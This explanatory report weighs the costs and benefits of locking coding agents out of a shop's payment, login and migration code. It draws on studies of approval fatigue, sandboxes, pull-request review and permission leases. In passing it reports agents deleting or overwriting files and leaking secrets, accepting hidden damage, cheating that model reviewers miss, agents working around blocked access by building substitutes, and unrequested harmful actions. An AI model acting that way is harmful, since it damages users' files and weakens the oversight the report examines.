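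By default, the job rejects a patch that includes a protected file, lists the files responsible and cancels the agent's other pending outputs, such as a comment explaining the change. If the team has chosen the issue policy instead, the issue contains a warning, instructions to review the change carefully and a link for creating the pull request.

### The saved-card proposal

The shop's earlier allowlist would block the whole saved-card patch. To receive the proposal, the shop has to drop the allowlist and depend on code-owner review. The migration, schema, charging code and screen then arrive in one draft, which both the payments team and the database team must approve. If the card processor also requires a new package, the patch changes `requirements.txt`, which GitHub protects. Under the issue policy, the entire patch then stays in the issue, not just the line that names the package.

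The shop could instead keep the allowlist and divide the work. The agent would submit the screen as a pull request and describe the charging code and the migration in an issue, and an engineer would write both. If the screen goes live first, customers can choose a saved card that the shop has no way to charge, so the engineer has to release the migration and the charging code before the screen or switch the screen off in `config/`. Reviewing the screen is also less useful, because the reviewer can't check it against charging code that doesn't exist yet.

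A better split gives each pull request changes that the shop can safely release separately. Adding an empty column affects no customer, so the migration can go first in a small pull request that the database team can read in a minute. The charging code and the screen depend on each other, so they belong together in a second pull request. GitHub's system allows several pull requests per run if the team raises the limit, but the tests for the second may fail until someone merges the first.

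### Staging changes in the filesystem

A pull request shows only files that Git tracks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version of the same idea, based on 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest pointed out a weakness.

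Among the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44 percent involved overwriting files, 39 percent deleting them and 17 percent leaking secrets. In 42 percent, the harm reached beyond the project, where a list of paths inside the repository has no effect. Where the outcome was known, the damage was at least partly unrecoverable in 40 percent of cases. People rarely publish reports when nothing goes wrong, so these figures describe the kinds of harm, not how often it happens.

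Human approval was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files. When a command opens `payments/charge.py` for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, directs the write to the copy and records the change in a journal. The agent then sees the edited version, while the original stays unchanged. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. The agent can't commit its own changes, so at the end the user reviews the net changes and either commits or discards them.

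YoloFS also supports path rules, including "read-only" and "ask before writing", which the user can add or change while the agent works. The shop might not need a read-only rule for `payments/`, since the agent could edit and test the charging code without affecting the original. The shop would still need another way to control access to its database, which YoloFS doesn't cover.

The team tested YoloFS with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other one. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, including a data migration that emptied files and deleted a folder. It accepted the damage as part of the task in the remaining three. In one of those, a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it.

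The real files were safe in all 11 tasks, but in those three only the user's final review could have kept them safe. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the problem. Staging can also reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99 percent of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 98 percent and 0.9 times without it. Codex's sandbox performed similarly, with a 100 percent success rate and 0.4 interruptions per task.

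### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the rate at 93 percent and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97 percent.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

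If the shop's engineers caught 13.6 percent of mistakes and the other three shares in the formula were each four-fifths, the restriction would remove 7 percent of the harm instead of 41 percent. The engineers might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake. But they could do worse, because a double charge can come from a missing line, which is harder to spot than a dangerous command on a single line. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing prompts with its classifier.

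The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share to just under 90 percent. But that result doesn't apply to edits to `payments/charge.py`. According to the March account, auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because people can review those edits later through version control. Unless the shop has a path rule, nothing checks an edit to the charging code until the finished change is reviewed.

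People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind rather than caught mistakes, but people approving everything out of habit wouldn't reject so many. For the shop, this is a reason to ask for one plan and one review of the finished code instead of a dozen separate prompts for edits to `payments/`.

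### How people review agents' pull requests

Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests get less human attention than people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub. That figure reflects the projects as much as the agents. In repositories that also had pull requests by people, 29 percent of agents' pull requests and 35 percent of people's had no review. Humans helped review about 30 percent of each.

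The content of the human comments differed, though. In those repositories, 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2 percent on people's pull requests.

Review practice may also have changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the same as for people's. However, for 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had launched the agent; the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

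Individual reviewers seem to become less strict with agent pull requests as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Between the first and second half of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

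Habit is one explanation, but agents also improved during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code when it is better. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the typical line comment was only 11 words long, so the text of comments is a poor guide to how carefully someone read the code. The number of comments is inconclusive too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than people's did but merged faster.

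Reviewers take more care over sensitive changes, at least when the changes are large. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related agent pull requests by searching for terms such as "auth" and "payment" and checking the results by hand. Maintainers merged 61.5 percent of those that had been closed, compared with 77.3 percent of other agent pull requests. They typically took 3.9 hours over the security-related ones and seven minutes over the others.

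Most of the gap in merge rates between security changes and others came from the size of the pull request, measured in the study by the length of its description. Among pull requests with short or medium descriptions, maintainers merged security changes as often as others and closed both within minutes. That is worrying for `auth/`, where a one-line mistake could let customers pay with anyone's card.

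None of these studies counted the mistakes that reviewers missed, so none measures *d* for pull requests. The closest evidence is the earlier study of coding sessions, in which most developers caught no security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. That result and the planted-command test suggest that four-fifths is optimistic for an ordinary review.

The shop could measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes the way Anthropic did. An engineer would add a known mistake to an occasional proposal, record whether the reviewer found it, and remove it before the merge. If the protected directories get 20 proposals a month, adding a mistake to one in ten would give 24 trials a year. If reviewers caught 18, the estimate would be 75 percent, with a plausible range of about 53 to 90 percent. That range is wide, but it would be enough to distinguish a working review from one that catches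 a seventh of mistakes.

Better proposals should also help. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review AI-written code depended on a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a named person who would answer for the code after the merge. On the saved-card job, the agent could list the cases it tried, such as a card that belongs to another customer, and the engineer who requested the feature could be the named person. These are stated preferences, so the survey doesn't establish that such proposals lead reviewers to find more mistakes.

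### Learning when to ask

If too many prompts make people stop reading them, a harness could try to ask only when the answer matters. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to ask from a developer's past decisions. A small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the edit, whether it is security-sensitive, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. The agent goes ahead silently with actions that score above 0.9, lists those between 0.2 and 0.9 for inspection afterwards, and asks first about anything lower. Developers can also set fixed rules that the learned model can't override, such as never writing to a particular directory.

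The test compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks that involved 11 write operations. Hedwig had learned from a simulated cautious developer, while Claude Code received that developer's preferences in written instructions. A separate model judged that this developer would want to be asked about four of the operations.

| Simulated developer | Agent | Times it asked | Needed questions asked | Unneeded questions |
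|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

This was a single run with no real developers, and Shukla and colleagues caution that results for authentication or data migrations may differ.

Real approvals may also be poor evidence of what a developer wants. In the test, Hedwig inferred that developers wanted fewer questions if they had approved at least 90 percent of actions. Claude Code users approve 93 to 97 percent of prompts, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. A system that treats habitual approval as trust would then prompt that user even less often. Hedwig limits the damage by keeping its check on plans that involve security-sensitive paths, and the shop could add fixed rules for its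 three directories. Those are path rules, though, so learning when to ask seems more useful for the rest of the repository than as a replacement for path rules.

### A reviewer other than the author

Separation of duties means that no one person should be able to both make a sensitive change and approve it. This can be mandatory for payment code. Card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Under version 4, published in 2022, if a business reviews its own payment software manually, the reviewer must know code review and secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. A business that leaves card entry entirely to its payment processor's own pages has far fewer duties under the standard.

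The requirement predates today's coding agents, and it isn't obvious who the author is when an engineer asks for a saved-cards feature and an agent writes the code. If the agent is the author, the engineer who assigned the task can review the code. If the agent is only a tool, the engineer is the author and someone else has to review it. The second reading fits the purpose of review better, because an engineer who forgot to specify that a card must belong to the customer using it is likely to miss the same point in the code.

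GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But if the agent has its own account, as it should for push rules to work, GitHub generally doesn't count the engineer who launched it as the pull request's author. That engineer could then ask the agent to change `payments/` and approve the change as a code owner. Requiring two approvals closes this gap, as long as both come from people.

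A second model is a weak substitute for a second person reviewing the change. *ImpossibleBench* found that model reviewers missed a large share of cheating on realistic tasks. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), maintainers merged 45 percent of agent pull requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68 percent of those reviewed only by humans, though merge rates don't show which kind of reviewer found more mistakes.

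### Letting agents write payment code under mandatory review

Some companies that depend on payments let agents write code freely and rely on people to review it. Stripe's *Minions* describes in-house agents that work unattended and produce complete pull requests. People review the code but write none of it. The second part reports over 1,300 merged pull requests a week.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the code these agents manage supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year. That code could include internal tools as well as the code that charges cards, so the figure doesn't show how much charging code the agents write. The number of merges also doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers caught. Still, the report is evidence that a company with a lot to lose considers human review a workable control for agent-written code.

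At the shop, the same engineer can end up reviewing the same lines of code under either a "deny" rule or mandatory review. Mandatory review lets the agent make the change where it belongs and test it, which removes the incentive to put a discount in `web/checkout.py`. The "deny" rule applies before any code runs, which matters if a developer's machine holds a live key for the card processor, because a test run of badly edited charging code could then charge real customers. Replacing that key with a test key would prevent this more directly.

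An engineer might read a patch more closely when applying it by hand than when clicking "approve", but none of these studies compares the two. Without that evidence, a shop with at least two engineers has good reason to prefer required code-owner review for `payments/`, with the agent working on its own branch. A shop with one engineer has no independent reviewer under either policy and would gain more from the sample orders and login tests described earlier, because their results don't depend on how closely anyone reads the patch.

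## What restrictions cost and when they pay

The sixth premise is that the harm avoided exceeds the work lost. A team can easily overlook the lost work because it is spread over many small delays.

### Where the time goes

On the saved-card job, the agent can finish only the new screen because deny rules block it from editing `payments/` and `db/migrations/`. An engineer then has to read the agent's description, make the other two edits, test them and integrate them with the screen. The engineer would have spent some of that time reviewing the change anyway, so only the extra time counts as a cost of the restriction. An extra hour and a half at $60 an hour comes to $90.

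The feature also has to wait until an engineer is free, which could take hours. An idle agent costs almost nothing, but the engineer who launched it has probably started something else and has to switch back. Haugland (2026) points out in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that engineers running several agents at once have to keep switching between approval prompts.

Some agents waste time retrying after a refusal. When Cursor's developers tested their coding tool's sandbox, agents often repeated the same blocked command without asking for more access. The developers changed the error message to name the restriction and, in some cases, suggest requesting permission. According to Haugland, agents then recovered far better and their test scores improved significantly. Claude Code's Auto mode returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in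 a session.

Restrictions need upkeep too. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

If write restrictions become too irritating, people may turn them off. Anthropic reported that 62 percent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or turned off those prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the prompt-skipping mode.

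### Security fixes that wait for a person

A path rule blocks repairs as well as mistakes. If an agent reading `auth/` for another task notices that the login check accepts expired session tokens, it can describe the flaw and propose a patch, but customers stay exposed until an engineer applies the patch.

Agents can now find flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic (2026) uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and published these totals on November 2:

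| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, so the share should rise. Anthropic says human review limits how many findings it can report, although 3,225 of the 5,087 went directly to maintainers without an outside check. In a critical review five months into the program, the security firm VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 percent of findings had reached a maintainer.

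This backlog built up because the models were examining other people's projects, whose maintainers have to accept any fix, not because of path rules. Companies that patch their own code seem to have moved faster. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

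The shop owns its code, so it could patch quickly too, but a deny rule makes every repair depend on an engineer. If a scan found 30 flaws in `auth/` and the only available engineer could fix two a day, the last flaw would stay open for 15 working days. If an agent could write the patches on a branch, the engineer would only have to review them.

### Twelve models under tighter limits

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictions affect agents' work. They used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are command-line jobs such as compiling software, repairing a Git repository and setting up a web server. Twelve models attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in all. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, Grok in its own harness, and the others in the Terminus-2 harness.

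- **Control:** The agent had administrator rights, could write anywhere and had unrestricted network access.
- **Non-root:** The agent ran as an ordinary user, with no added limits on files or the network.
- **Strict:** The agent ran as an ordinary user with no way to regain administrator rights. The operating system's directories and most of the home directory were read-only, and the agent could reach only 205 approved internet domains, plus the one serving its harness.

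The agents weren't told about the limits and discovered them through ordinary error messages. The project workspace stayed writable. The table gives the percentage of successful runs under each policy and the increase in cost from the control to the strict policy.

| Model | Control | Non-root | Strict | Added cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 23% |
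| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 55.1 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 34% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 167% |

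Every model succeeded less often and cost more under the strict policy. The average success rate was about 74 percent under the control policy, 61 percent when the models ran as an ordinary user and 59 percent under the strict policy, so most of the drop came from removing administrator rights. The strict policy added between 2 and 87 cents per task, which is trivial next to the cost of an engineer's time.

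The strict policy makes seven of the tasks impossible. Six require writing to a read-only system directory, and one requires a file from a blocked website. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5 percent to 66.9 percent when agents ran as an ordinary user, and to 65.1 percent under the strict policy.

Agents rarely gave up when they ran into a limit. On those 82 tasks, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. Timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent, and wrong solutions from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. Successful runs also took 13 percent longer and used 26 percent more tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for.

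Most of the loss came from tasks whose usual solution conflicted with the policy. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy, agents' success rate went from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent.

Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 of the 3,204 runs under the strict policy, and the system refused at least one action in 675 of them (33 percent). The network limits affected 500 runs, the privilege limits 283 and the read-only directories 158, with some runs hitting more than one kind. Runs that hit the network limits had 10.5 refusals on average, partly because some programs retry automatically. Runs that hit a read-only directory had exactly one each, and the agent didn't try that write again.

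### How closely this resembles a lock on three directories

These results probably overstate the effect of the shop's denylist on most tasks. The denylist doesn't remove administrator rights or network access, and only 8 percent of the recorded runs hit a read-only directory. The shop can also tell its agent about the denylist, whereas the agents in the study had to work out what the errors meant.

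The average understates the problem for tasks that require editing a protected file. The closest examples in the study are the six tasks that required writing to a read-only directory, which no agent could complete under the strict policy. A deny rule would block the saved-card job in the same way, and a better model wouldn't help. The benchmark counts such a task as a failure, but an engineer at the shop can finish it, so the shop mostly loses the engineer's time.

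Elsewhere in the study, agents could often use the writable workspace to build a substitute for whatever the policy blocked. In 200 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, the typical cost roughly tripled on both, and the researchers who read the runs found that building substitutes accounted for nearly all of the increase. The success rate stayed at 84 percent on one task but fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other. In the shop's repository, building a substitute for blocked code would be displacement and would leave pricing logic in two places.

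The shop can estimate its own burden from the restrictions more directly by checking which past changes touched the three directories. In the earlier example, 20 of the month's 100 changes did. Those 20 would account for almost all of the burden, because the other 80 would go ahead much as before.

### Unwanted edits and fewer prompts

An unrestricted agent also takes up time, because someone has to undo its unwanted edits. One of the 15 developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* said he took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. He didn't want to give it that autonomy because "maybe you're not right always". Another developer preferred to review each change, and a third wrote a configuration file to constrain the agent before starting work. They came up with these precautions without formal guidance from their employers.

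One person's experience shows that a lock can save work even when no serious accident is at stake, though it doesn't show how common unwanted edits are. He gave up a lot by blocking all writes, since the agent couldn't even fix a style sheet. A rule that blocked writes in only three directories would let the agent do most of its work.

Broad limits can save time when they replace permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets commands write only inside the working directory. In the company's own use, this cut prompts by 84 percent. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither figure measures how much more work people finished.

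Anthropic found that, at companies that adopted Auto mode, people who use it ship about 25 percent more pull requests. This figure is for Auto mode rather than a sandbox. The mode may not have caused the whole difference, because people who choose it may already rely on agents more than their colleagues do.

These figures all come from vendors describing their own products. But they support the earlier advice to combine a sandbox with the three deny rules, since the agent would then rarely interrupt anyone on an ordinary task.

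### A rule for deciding

A restriction is worth having when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that a change contains a serious mistake, and d is the extra share of those mistakes that the restriction catches, beyond what ordinary tests and review would catch. L is the loss from one such mistake, and c is the labor and delay that the restriction adds to each change. (The earlier formula for harm avoided used c and d for other quantities.)

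Suppose a serious mistake costs the shop $20,000 and the restriction raises the share of these mistakes that are caught by 50 percentage points. Each stopped change costs $120, which is the earlier $90 in labor plus $30 for the delay. If 2 percent of changes contain a serious mistake, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $200 per stopped change, for a net gain of $80. If only 0.2 percent do, the benefit is $20 and the shop loses $100 on each stopped change.

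The break-even value of p is c / (d × L), which is $120 / $10,000, or 1.2 percent, about one serious mistake in every 83 changes. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the size of the loss, using the two mistakes priced earlier and keeping d at one-half.

| Mistake | Loss | Break-even p if each stop costs $120 | Break-even p if each stop costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge | $1,200 | 20% | 5% |
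| Serious mistake in the example above | $20,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Dropped column | $100,000 | 0.24% | 0.06% |

Each stop costs $120, so a lock that prevented only the double charge would be worth its cost only if agents made that mistake in at least one in five changes. A lock that prevents dropped columns is much easier to justify.

When a restriction also stops harmless changes, the sensitive ones must contain serious mistakes more often for it to pay for itself. In the earlier month of 100 changes, the denylist stopped 12 sensitive changes and eight harmless ones. If 2 percent of the sensitive changes contained a serious mistake and none of the harmless ones did, p across all 20 would be 1.2 percent, which is the break-even point. The shop would spend $2,400 a month on the restriction and avoid $2,400 in expected losses.

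Delaying a security fix also raises c. If an open flaw in `auth/` has an expected cost of $50 a day and the fix waits four extra days, c for that change rises from $120 to $320, and the break-even p becomes 3.2 percent.

### Which inputs are unknown

The shop can measure c by recording how long engineers spend on stopped changes and how long those changes wait. It can estimate part of L from its own records of losses such as refunds and lost sales, but it has to guess how much it would lose in a kind of accident it has never had.

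The value of d depends on how well people review. The shop could plant known mistakes in proposals, as described earlier, to measure what share a reviewer catches under the restriction. To find the *extra* share, it would also have to plant similar mistakes in changes that go through its ordinary tests and review.

No published study seems to measure p for agents' changes to payment, login or migration code, and a small shop can't measure it quickly. If 100 changes in a row contain no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, so the shop still couldn't tell whether the lock is worthwhile. Showing that p is below 1.2 percent takes about 250 changes without a serious mistake. At 20 changes a month, that takes more than a year, and the shop will probably have switched to a newer model by then.

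The most useful input to reduce is c, because the shop controls it and halving it halves the mistake rate at which the restriction becomes worthwhile.

### Granting write access for one task

One way to lower c is to give the agent write access to a protected directory only during jobs that need it. For the saved-card job, an engineer would unlock `payments/` and `db/migrations/` but keep `auth/` locked. The agent could then do the whole job on a branch, and the code's owners would review the changes before the merge. On jobs unrelated to payments, the lock would still prevent the unrequested edits that the developer in the interview study complained about.

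Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a system that handles such grants automatically:

1. The agent starts with a small set of permissions, its baseline. Its owner also sets an outer limit on what it may request.
2. When a task needs more, the agent requests it. The system grants it as a lease, which lasts at most 20 minutes for write access or 60 minutes for read access in the paper's example.
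3. While the lease lasts, the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. Write access costs three times as much as read access, and the price rises with repeated requests. It also rises as the session comes closer to combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. The system refuses any request that would complete that combination.
4. If the agent can't afford a permitted request, the system passes the request to the owner.
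5. The extra access ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it up or the budget runs out. If the agent needs the same access on many tasks, the system suggests that the owner consider making it permanent.

In the paper's example, an agent fixing a failing build first pays 1.5 units a minute to read the code. After six minutes it requests write access too, which raises the price to 14 units a minute, and six minutes later it finishes and gives up both. The task costs 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and left the agent able to write for more than three times as long.

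This is a simulation with settings chosen for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether real agents would respond to the prices. They also note that some harm takes only seconds, so a short lease doesn't make the access safe. An agent could easily make a bad edit to `payments/charge.py` in six minutes, so the shop would still need the review before the merge.

A small team can get most of the benefit by hand. The engineer makes a separate working copy of the repository, removes the two deny rules there, and deletes the copy when the job is done. Deleting the copy also removes the exception, as long as the engineer keeps the edited settings file out of the pull request.

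### Asking instead of denying

An "ask" rule holds up each change less than a deny rule, because the agent can finish the job as soon as someone approves. It also catches fewer mistakes if people tire of the prompts and approve them without checking. Anthropic graded a set of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production data, compared with 2.4 percent in Auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap, but the result gives little reason to expect much from approval prompts.

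Readers can use the decision rule to compare the options. In this table a serious mistake still costs $20,000, and the values of d and c for the last two rows are guesses.

| Policy | d | c | Break-even p | Net gain per change if p is 2% | Net gain per change if p is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, with an engineer applying the change | 0.5 | $120 | 1.2% | $80 | −$100 |
| Temporary grant, with an owner's review before the merge | 0.3 | $30 | 0.5% | $90 | −$18 |
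| Ask before each edit | 0.1 | $5 | 0.25% | $35 | −$1 |

With these figures, the temporary grant is slightly better than the deny rule even when mistakes are common, because it costs a quarter as much. But if the owner's review caught only an extra tenth of mistakes, the grant's gain at 2 percent would fall from $90 to $10, and the deny rule would be better. When mistakes are rare, all three cost more than they save, though asking loses almost no money.

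### Narrower lists

A shorter list of restrictions stops the agent less often. At the self-driving company Nuro, engineers deny only the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a directory and everything in it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one Nuro engineer who uses Auto mode for all his coding but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams, such as when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him.

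The shop could similarly narrow its own list by protecting the files in `payments/` that calculate and submit charges but leaving the documentation and tests of minor features writable. For migrations, it could let the agent write scripts that add columns and require an engineer only for scripts that delete data or for edits to migrations that have already run. However, a path rule alone can't make that distinction.

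Suppose the shorter list stops ten changes a month instead of 20, and nine of the ten are sensitive. If 2 percent of sensitive changes contain a serious mistake, the restriction avoids $1,800 a month in expected losses, down from $2,400, but costs only $1,200. The shop gains $600 a month, whereas it only broke even with the full list. The three sensitive changes that the shorter list no longer stops should be the least dangerous of the 12, and choosing them well requires someone who knows the code.
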